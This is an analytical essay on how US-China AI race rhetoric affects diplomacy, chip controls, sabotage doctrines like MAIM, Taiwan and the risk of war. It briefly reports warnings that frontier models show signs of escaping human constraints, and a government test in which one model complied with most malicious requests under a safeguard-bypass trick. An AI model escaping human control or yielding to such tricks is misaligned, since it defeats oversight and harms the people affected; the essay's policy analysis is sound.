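These results are modest, because a channel lets officials talk without obliging either government to do anything, and "guardrails" could mean almost any rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough in Shenzhen. The rhetoric did not stop the two governments from talking, but it may have kept them from agreeing on more. Trump's advisers have argued that China might promise restraint, break its word and use the time to get ahead. A treasury secretary who talks about "good guys" and "bad guys", as Bessent did before a House committee, makes that suspicion harder to overcome. The rhetoric may therefore limit what Washington is willing to sign at least as much as it limits what Beijing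 is willing to sign.

Distrust also matters more for AI than it did for missiles. Satellites could count Soviet missile silos, so the SALT negotiators did not have to trust each other very much. Amodei cites SALT as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI. The New Indian Express objects that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Until there is a way to check, a serious agreement will need more goodwill than arms control did, and insults will do more harm.

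### Fear of losing control

Some Chinese officials may have entered talks because they fear AI, not because of anything Americans said. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence", Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

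The party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the essay is better evidence of what Chinese leaders are prepared to believe than an editorial in the Global Times, which has an English edition for foreign readers. The essay also appeared after the White House had talked constantly about winning for more than a year, which is evidence against the idea that race rhetoric prevents Chinese officials from taking shared dangers seriously. But the essay did not change any rules by itself, and the party has run campaigns against many dangers while continuing to pursue the technology that caused them.

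An essay by Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, shows how fear of AI and fear of America can go together. Chen urged China to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks. The risks he described included hostile forces using AI to threaten China's political system, ideology and critical infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations" of using their lead to hold back innovation elsewhere, which The Korea Times takes as a reference to the United States. The essay was published only a day after Amodei's, so it was probably not a reply. An official with these views could support stricter rules at home and still distrust any American proposal.

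Homeland Security News Wire carries a more hopeful interpretation by a scholar of international relations, who thinks Beijing is presenting unregulated AI as a common threat rather than a race. That may well be true, but the position also suits a country that is behind, because China would gain if the leading country slowed down. China also looks reasonable to other governments when it calls for cooperation while an American president denounces it.

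### China's own advocates of safety

Race rhetoric could also weaken the people in China who want stricter safety rules. Several of the most influential belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. The association's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

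These people have to persuade a government that wants AI mainly for economic growth. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan may have made that harder by opening with a line about "global dominance". A Chinese official who wants fewer rules can now quote the plan and ask why China should restrict its companies while the United States pushes ahead, just as American lobbyists cite China's ambitions to Congress.

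There is little public evidence of a large effect. The association was already weak within China before the Action Plan. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that its main role was to represent China abroad and that it did not seem designed to test frontier models. Since the plan came out, Xi has called for human control of AI, and *Qiushi* has published warnings similar to Yao's and Xue's. The rhetoric could still have done damage that outsiders can't see, because an adviser who loses an argument in a closed meeting leaves no record of it. The advocates might have achieved more than warnings by now if Washington had talked differently.

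### Words or chips

Defenders of tough language reply to critics that Beijing cares about what Washington does and hardly at all about what Americans say. China's retaliation supports them. In December 2024, one day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and weapons. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths shortly after Washington extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In November 2026 its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rule on remote access. Amodei's essay led to an answer at a press conference and some angry articles, but no reported retaliation.

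Gentler language has not made the controls more acceptable to Beijing either. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described them as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and open trade in everything else. In March 2023 Xi still accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression".

Beijing's outrage also looks selective. Trump talked about winning AI more bluntly than Amodei did and had far more power to act on it. But Xi gave Trump a rare airport welcome in Shenzhen, hugged him, and praised his work on relations as "one for the history books". The Cold War editorial was aimed at Amodei, who cannot approve or block chip shipments. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was "Xi's best option" for stopping further controls, which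 would explain why Chinese officials were polite to him. Attacking an executive ten days before the planned September summit let them complain about chip policy without offending the president.

Chinese labs distill American models, and they also read about the methods behind them and copy what has worked. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting in a cycle race, where a rider saves energy by staying behind the leader. It argues that if American labs delayed each new model by six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might not change much. The speed of Chinese AI therefore depends partly on what American labs release, regardless of how anyone talks about a race.

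Chip policy looks more like Jervis's spiral than the safety talks do. Washington adds a control, Beijing retaliates or buys more from Huawei, and American officials see Huawei's growth as another reason for controls. But deterrence also explains some of what has happened. After China's rare earth controls of October 2025, both governments suspended their newest measures for a year, which suggests that a credible threat worked on Washington. A defender of pressure can also argue that China agreed to talk about AI safety because it is behind and short of chips, which nobody outside the Chinese leadership can disprove.

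Washington's approval of Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China is the closest thing to an experiment with concessions. Under the spiral model, China should have responded with a friendly step, and under the deterrence model, it should have taken the chips and asked for better ones. Beijing instead kept most of the chips out, probably in part because Chinese officials expected the concession to be temporary. That expectation was reasonable after several years of changing controls, and a few kinder speeches would probably not have changed it.

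Even so, the rhetoric is hard to separate from the chip controls, because it often signals what policy will follow. In September 2022 Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The first broad export controls came three weeks later. In September 2026 Amodei used almost the same phrase in an essay and asked Washington to stop China from using data centres abroad. The rule against remote access came nine weeks later. The essay may have had no influence on the rule, but a Chinese official who read it as a preview of American policy would have been right on this point.

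Beijing also infers the purpose of the chip controls from the language used to justify them. If Washington limits chips only to keep them out of Chinese weapons, China can imagine an agreement that would end the limits. If the aim is a lead "as large as possible", the limits have no natural end, because the lead could always be larger. Bauschard fears that Beijing would then see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window" and could be tempted to act before it shut.

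## How AI rivalry could lead to sabotage or war

A government that expects a rival to gain a lasting advantage has a reason to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that a country racing to superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. They think a race makes war more likely because it speeds up the automation of weapons, makes it hard to tell which side is stronger, and makes each side fear that the other is about to pull ahead. But they also see reasons to doubt that either government would start a war over AI.

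### Attacking while there is still time

A preventive attack differs from a pre-emptive one, which a state launches when it thinks an enemy is about to strike.

A government might be tempted to launch a preventive attack if it expects to lose less by attacking than by waiting. Suppose it believes that its rival, if left alone, has a probability q of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and that this would be a loss of size L. An attack would stop the rival with probability r but would bring additional expected losses c, including those from retaliation and the risk of nuclear war. Waiting has an expected loss of qL. Attacking has an expected loss of (1 − r)qL + c, because the attack may fail. Attacking therefore looks better when rqL is greater than c.

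Suppose a government thinks nuclear war would be exactly as bad as domination by its rival. If it is 80% sure the rival will succeed, and gives an attack a 50% chance of stopping it, attacking would lower the risk of domination by 40 percentage points, so the government would accept up to a 40% risk of nuclear war. If it put the rival's chances at 10% and the attack's at 20%, it would accept a risk of up to only 2%. These numbers are invented, and a real government would also compare an attack with safer choices, such as speeding up its own work.

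Race rhetoric is largely about q and L, and has little effect on whether an attack would work. Claiming that AGI is a year away raises q, and President Trump's slogan that "whoever wins AI, wins" raises L. Progress in AI can raise q on its own, but L depends on guesses about a world nobody has seen, so rhetoric can influence it more.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, argues that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, and expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. People who talk about a race to superintelligence often make all four claims.

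Many warnings about powerful AI are sincere. Drawing on this research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked in *Import AI 430* whether advisers should explain to policymakers how powerful AI might become, if believing it makes leaders more likely to attack (Clark, 2025). Keeping leaders ignorant is also dangerous. Critics of race rhetoric can't fully escape this problem, because an honest warning about superintelligence may frighten a foreign government as much as an exaggerated one.

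Some American analysts discuss preventive strikes in public. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, urged the US government to study how it could stop China from achieving AGI first. The options ranged from diplomacy and espionage to military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. Stokes also wanted officials to weigh the risk that such strikes would start a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that bombing data centres over what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". Stokes was recommending preparation for a surprise Chinese breakthrough, not an attack now. But that distinction may not reassure Chinese officials, just as it would reassure few people in Washington if a well-known Beijing institute proposed studying strikes on data centres in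 Texas.

The historical record is more comforting. States have bombed rivals' nuclear programmes, but only when the rival had no nuclear weapons. Israel attacked reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian sites in 2025. But during the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it did not attack the Soviet Union. In September 1964, weeks before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson's administration also decided against striking China's nuclear programme.

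Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so c is enormous. Citing Burdette and Demelash, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. A strike might also fail to destroy the programme, and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that neither country would go to war if one government could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

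According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, but leaders may also hesitate to take great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. Confident rhetoric about a finish line removes some of the doubt that would hold them back.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

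The size of L depends mostly on whether superintelligence could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. If it could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down every missile, the country without it would be defenceless. Leopold Aschenbrenner and others have publicly raised this possibility.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AGI would let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that the state would have to destroy practically all of a well-prepared rival's weapons at once, in an operation too complex to rely on and impossible to test in the real world. The rival could respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from any network, and other ways of delivering a warhead. Fearon thinks a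 perfect missile defence is equally unlikely, so a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons and turn societies against themselves.

If Fearon is right, losing an AI race might make a country poorer and weaker but would not expose it to conquest, so the country would have much less reason to start a war. Rendall and colleagues object that people speculating about how a superintelligence would attack a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but Fearon points to specific obstacles, several of them physical, and the warning applies to almost any claim about superintelligence, including the claim that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

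Their stronger reply is that leaders may fear a disarming strike that could never work, and that fear alone could make them quick to fire in a crisis. Karl Mueller of RAND likewise argues in the 2025 collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever it can really do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, warns there that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first". China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so its leaders have more cause to worry. When prominent Americans say that AI might soon cancel out nuclear deterrence, they encourage this fear, and Fearon's technical objections can reduce it only if Chinese leaders accept them.

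### Sabotage that gets out of hand

A cyberattack seems a much safer way to slow a rival than a missile strike. Around 2010, the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Iran repaired the damage and did not go to war. Judging by that precedent, sabotage of an AI lab might lead only to a delay and public condemnation.

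The precedent is a weaker guide to China, which could retaliate against the United States in many more ways than Iran could. Chinese engineers who found an intruder in a data centre's power system might be unable to tell whether the aim was to spoil one training run or to prepare for a wider war. They might also blame sabotage for an ordinary fault. Attackers also have trouble judging what an attack will disrupt, because a data centre may share electricity or network equipment with hospitals and military bases.

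Mueller's chapter in the 2025 collection describes three ways to discourage such attacks. A state can protect its facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reward restraint, for example by sharing technology. Threats of retaliation work badly against sabotage because the victim may not know who did it.

*Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026, with players acting as American policymakers. In the scenario, China exploited public anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players found it hard to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack, and struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond. The designers chose China as the attacker, so the games are evidence about how Americans might react, not about what Beijing would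 do. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by the British Foreign Office, examines how disrupting or manipulating military AI could affect escalation and trust between states.

Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. The buildings belonged to a large American company and were within range, which was reason enough to attack them even without a belief in superintelligence.

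Rhetoric could change how a government reacts to sabotage. Officials who see an AI model as a commercial product will probably treat an attack on it as crime or espionage. But if officials have told the public for years that national survival depends on winning the AI race, they will find it harder to respond only with indictments.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Six weeks earlier, Wang had bought the advertisement saying that America must win the AI war. The paper calls its proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, summarise it as an analogue of nuclear mutually assured destruction, in which rivals respond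 to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage.

Under MAIM, each country spies on the other's AI projects. If one seems to be making a bid for dominance, the other begins with covert cyberattacks on its training runs, can go on to attack the power supply or cooling systems, and can bomb the data centres as a last resort. In theory, neither country makes the attempt because both know this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought something like this already existed, and advised governments to make it more stable by discussing the steps of escalation openly and building data centres far from cities. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly because they expected China to resist it.

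Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Under mutually assured destruction, a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires it to attack first, based on an intelligence estimate of what an AI system will soon be able to do. A bid for dominance may look much like the training of an ordinary commercial model. The two sides might also have different thresholds for attacking, and one could cross the other's without knowing it.

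Sabotage may also fail. Labs save copies of a model throughout training, so if a run is ruined they lose time but not everything they have learned. They can spread the work over several sites, and better algorithms may reduce the number of chips they need. "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", by the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, critiques the strategy. If cyberattacks fail, the remaining threat is to bomb a nuclear power's territory, and the other side may not believe that threat.

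The threat of sabotage might also fail so often that countries end up carrying it out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of moves by the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Such models depend heavily on the payoffs their designers choose, but this one illustrates how deterrence could give way to regular attacks.

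Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that the alternatives may be worse. A government that fears domination will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has named it, and rivals who have discussed the steps of escalation beforehand may be less likely to go straight to missile strikes. The plan also doesn't require certainty, because even a moderate chance that China would ruin a $100 billion training effort might persuade Washington to negotiate first.

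A bigger disagreement is about whether data centres should be easy to attack. MAIM works only if they stay vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the AI industry more resilient. It draws on a different part of nuclear history. In the 1950s each superpower feared that a surprise attack could disarm it. By the late 1960s both had weapons that could survive an attack, so their leaders no longer had to decide everything immediately. On the podcast RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger said that "time is an asset". A resilient American AI industry would give Washington more time in a crisis, but it could also make an American bid for dominance impossible to stop, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such a bid would provoke China.

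In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favors combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Mazarr also notes that a great power might fear a rival's superintelligence because it could threaten humanity, not only because the rival could use it to dominate others. A government with that fear might sabotage a project run by a country it otherwise trusted.

Rhetoric is a particular problem for MAIM because each side has to recognise when the other is making a bid for dominance. In its AI Action Plan, the White House used "global dominance" mostly to mean market share and technical standards, but a Chinese official applying the MAIM test could reasonably read the phrase as declaring such a bid.

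### Taiwan and its chips

The United States and China could go to war over Taiwan even if they weren't competing over AI. The Chinese Communist Party claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. AI adds to the danger because American labs get nearly all of their advanced chips from factories there.

China would probably gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip factories, which need foreign machines, materials and technical support and might not survive the fighting, but it could gain more by stopping their production. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was close to a decisive strategic advantage from AI, they could try to prevent it by blockading Taiwan, which would cut off chips to American AI companies without an attack on American territory. Export controls reduce what China would lose from a blockade but don't eliminate it, because most of the chips that Chinese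 companies rent abroad or smuggle in also come from Taiwan.

The chips also give the United States a stronger reason to defend the island, which might deter an attack, so it isn't obvious that they make an invasion more likely. Rendall and colleagues' narrower claim, about a crisis turning into war, is easier to support. Once ships are facing each other in the strait, a leader who thinks the chips will decide who dominates the world has more to lose by backing down.

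The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, ran an exercise about a war over Taiwan in 2030 and concluded that it would create strong pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region, though the countries might avoid a full strategic nuclear exchange. The designers had scripted nuclear escalation to occur three weeks into the fighting, so the exercise is useful for thinking about how bad such a war could become, but not for estimating how likely it is.

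China's leaders have wanted Taiwan since 1949, so race rhetoric would mainly affect the timing of any attempt to take it. Leaders who expect China to get stronger every year can wait, but they may think they have to act sooner if they believe American superintelligence is two years away. Chip controls can give them the same impression.

### Misjudging who is stronger

Countries can also go to war because they disagree about who would win. As Fearon explained in a 1995 article, war harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, but they may fail to find it if they have different information about their strength.

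Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 10 in damage to each. If both think country A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects a war to leave it with 50 and will accept any settlement that gives it more. B expects a war to leave it with 30, so it will let A have up to 70, and they can settle anywhere between 50 and 70. Now suppose A thinks its AI gives it an 80% chance, while B puts A's chances at 50%. A demands at least 70 and B offers at most 60, so no settlement satisfies both. In general, bargaining fails when the gap between their estimates is larger than the combined damage from war. Nuclear weapons make that damage so great that a gap in estimates alone should rarely be enough to cause a war, but each side may also misjudge whether the other will back down.

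AI makes large gaps between estimates of national strength more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. For example, the difference between American and Chinese models looks much larger in hacking tests than in chatbot rankings. A country may also enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already broken into its systems. Private companies developed more than 90% of the leading models in 2025, which also makes it harder for governments to judge national strength. Participants in a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) faced this difficulty when they had to decide whether claims about new AI capabilities were true.

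CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* cautions that much of the argument about AI and instability has not gone beyond the existing literature. Still, there is good reason to think that rhetoric makes misjudgement worse. An executive seeking investment may exaggerate what a model can do, and one seeking government support may exaggerate what China can do. Foreign intelligence services hear both claims. David Frelinger describes "self-induced fears" about AGI, which can arise in Washington or Beijing before the technology exists.

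Military AI can also make mistakes. On 26 September 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept it before senior officials discovered the error, according to Al Bayan (2026), an Emirati newspaper summarising an analysis in The National Interest. People might not catch such a mistake in time if a race leads armed forces to automate more decisions and leave less time for each, as Rendall and colleagues fear. Race rhetoric plays a smaller part here than elsewhere, because commanders want fast systems for ordinary military reasons. But officials who believe they must move fast to win will be more tempted to remove human checks.

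Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in her chapter of the 2025 collection that the most dangerous time is an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. A faster and more transparent race could shorten that period and give everyone similar expectations. AGI might then help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings. On this view, slowing down could increase the risk of war by prolonging the uncertainty.

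Brundage's chapter argues nearly the opposite, that fierce competition makes companies and countries neglect safety and security, with worse consequences as AI improves. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on transparency, and governments in a race have strong reasons to keep secrets. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* adds that a state can't prove it is holding back unless both it and its rival can see what its own AI industry is doing. Someone persuaded by Kreps should therefore want audits and incident reports as well as speed. American race rhetoric is often used to argue for speed and against the regulation that would provide this transparency.

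### What past arms races suggest

Political scientists have tried to measure how often arms races end in war. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Arms races had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those became wars (82%). Of the 71 disputes without an arms race, 3 became wars (4%).

Critics noticed that many of Wallace's wars were parts of the two world wars, which Wallace had counted separately for each pair of countries. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such cases and counted an arms race only if both countries had increased military spending by an average of at least 8% a year over the previous three years. By this count, only 3 of 12 disputes with an arms race led to war (25%), and 10 of the 13 wars began without one. These changes removed most of the effect Wallace had found for the same period.

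Later researchers looked at the relationship between the countries as well as their weapons. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison studied pairs of states that were already rivals, identifying their arms races separately from their disputes. They found that disputes and wars were more likely during arms races. In 2011, Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl compared different kinds of relationship and concluded that an arms race is most dangerous between rivals that already have a long record of hostility. Between states without that history, an arms build-up is a much weaker predictor of war.

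The United States and China fit the more dangerous description. They have argued over Taiwan for more than 70 years and were already trade and military rivals before the AI boom. However, Susan Sample found that the link between arms build-ups and war among major powers was strong before 1945 and disappeared afterwards, possibly because of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had the largest arms race in history but never fought each other directly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the risk was high throughout the Cold War and that the superpowers managed it, sometimes barely. The superpowers had hours to make decisions and ways to talk to each other, and AI may reduce the time available for such decisions.

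None of these studies can show that arms races cause wars. Countries buy weapons when they expect to fight, so the expectation of war can produce both the arms race and the war. Britain rearmed in the late 1930s because Hitler was threatening Europe, and rearming less would not have made him peaceful. Statisticians can compare countries with similar histories, but they can't measure what every leader privately intended. Studies that look only at existing disputes also miss cases where one side's weapons deterred the other from starting one.

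It is also uncertain how far the results apply to AI. The researchers measured military budgets and the size of armies, but private companies pay for most American AI development and sell much of it to civilians. The researchers also didn't measure rhetoric, so their statistics can't show whether calling something a race has an effect apart from the race itself.

There is no past AI race to study, so RAND designed a game called Breakwater to explore when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. The game can't provide the probability of a war, because people may take risks in it that they would never take in office. RAND is also using the game to study how beliefs about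 the speed and direction of AI development affect the risks that players accept. Researchers could take this further by telling some teams that the winner will dominate the world for good and others that leads are short, then seeing which teams attack.

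## The case that warning about China reduces the danger

Many people who warn about China want to prevent a war or an AI disaster as much as their critics do. They think a wide American lead is the best protection against both, and that the United States will waste its lead if officials don't understand what it is for. At its strongest, their argument is:

1. Powerful AI could entrench authoritarian rule. Dictators have always depended on police, soldiers and censors, who can refuse orders, and AI could do their work instead.
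2. A close contest between democracies and dictatorships is the most dangerous kind, because neither side dares to stop and fix a problem.
3. A large lead gives democracies time to make AI safe, and the bargaining power to get China to accept safety rules.
4. Protecting the lead costs companies money and angers Beijing, so governments will not do it unless someone tells them plainly what is at stake.

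Only the last claim is about rhetoric. Someone can accept the other three and still think hostile language is a bad way to act on them.

### "Situational Awareness" and the entente

Leopold Aschenbrenner put these ideas together in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he predicted that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI would amount to a lead of 20 or 30 years in weapons. He thinks the American-led coalition had roughly that advantage over Iraq in 1991, when it destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own.

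Aschenbrenner thought a country only two months ahead would have to rush through the most dangerous period, while a country two years ahead could use part of its lead to make AI safer, for example by delaying for six months or moving much of its compute to safety research. In his plan, Washington would offer China a deal once China could see that it had lost. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

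He dismissed an earlier treaty as "fanciful". The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a country that cheated might win outright.

That October, Dario Amodei proposed a similar plan, the "entente strategy", in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would permanently keep the dominance they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman quote "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991" as examples of language that would give Beijing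 good reason to fear for its security.

A more recent version of the proposal, in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), is open to more countries. Coalition members would share chips, defend each other, coordinate safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join if they met these standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. But the coalition would still deny chips to outsiders and try to make staying out increasingly unattractive. Amodei also writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

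### Anthropic's two scenarios

The most detailed statement of the defenders' case is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which the company published on 14 May 2026. President Trump was visiting China at the time and Congress was debating chip controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out. Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028 and describes two ways the competition could look by then:

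| | The United States protects its lead | The United States does not |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| China's access to American chips | Tighter controls and better-funded enforcement | Smuggling, rented computers abroad and looser controls |
| Use of AI worldwide | Mostly American | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
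| Cybersecurity | Democracies repair their systems first | Chinese hackers get further into critical infrastructure |

The plan relies on the United States having more compute than China. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's total output will halve relative to Nvidia's in 2027, and a study that found the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stricter controls. It argues that Chinese engineers can't make up for having less compute with better algorithms, because finding them also takes a lot of compute for experiments. The company therefore wants Washington to close the gaps in its chip controls, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI.

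Anthropic says that if Chinese labs are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to skip safety tests and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It also thinks Chinese labs are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. American government testers found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse, but weak evidence about whether Chinese labs would lose control of a more powerful system.

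Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety where possible, and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. But the US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a safety channel, when the US lead was only about six months, so talks can at least begin without the lead Anthropic wants.

The company is also wary of the word "race", which it says can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". It prefers to describe a continuing contest on four fronts: building the best models, using them at home, selling them abroad and keeping society stable as the economy changes. This is more careful than most American rhetoric about China. But Anthropic also writes of "a race for compute" and ends by supporting those who want democracies to be "winning in 2028", so it still describes a contest with a winner and a loser.

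It also presents 2026 as possibly the only chance to secure the lead. One missed year should matter less in a contest that never ends, but Anthropic argues that leads compound because the best models help build their successors. A country that falls behind at the wrong time may therefore never catch up, which has much the same effect as a finish line.

### Whom a lead would protect

The fear of AI-powered dictatorship has a solid basis. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control the population. But they did this with AI far weaker than today's, so a government can repress its citizens without the best models. An American lead of two years would do more to protect Taiwan or the United States than people in Xinjiang. Anthropic's best reply is that better models would make repression cheaper and easier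 to export.

Winning the race could also endanger democracy in the United States. Katzke and Futerman point out that if superintelligence could defeat any foreign army, the few people who controlled it, perhaps at a single company or security agency, could probably defeat their opponents at home too. A hurried, secret project would give Congress and the public little chance to restrain them.

Amodei accepts much of this. In the June essay he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI. He proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and giving a court or legal panel the power to switch off those the armed forces use elsewhere. Such limits would have to be in place before anyone won the race, because the winner could refuse them afterwards. The case for American leadership therefore depends partly on laws that limit the United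 States' own use of AI.

### Whether the leader would slow down

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. Anthropic's good scenario doesn't describe anyone doing this. The lead keeps growing, and democracies use the extra time to set rules and repair their computer systems. Amodei did ask the industry to slow down four months later, but in November the research group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Faster research can include faster safety research, but the lead over China had not made Anthropic slow down.

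Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz is only partly convinced, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company and sometimes does not.

The larger problem is that Anthropic's nearest competitors are American. Even with a long lead over China, Anthropic couldn't slow down without losing its much shorter lead over those competitors. American labs would have to slow down together, by agreement or because the law required it.

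AI labs have begun to discuss how to pace AI development. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs set limits using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its makers train it to be a useful assistant. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss figures, which labs rarely do. He also warned that the measure leaves out later training, when models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so a lab could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model.

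Slowing down may shrink the American lead less than defenders assume. ChinaTalk notes that each improvement in AI takes several times as much compute as the one before. If each step took ten times as much, a lab that gave up half its compute would fall behind by only about 30% of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. This supports Aschenbrenner's idea that the United States could use some of its lead to slow down. It also suggests that the country could start slowing down now, without waiting for a longer lead or an agreement with China.

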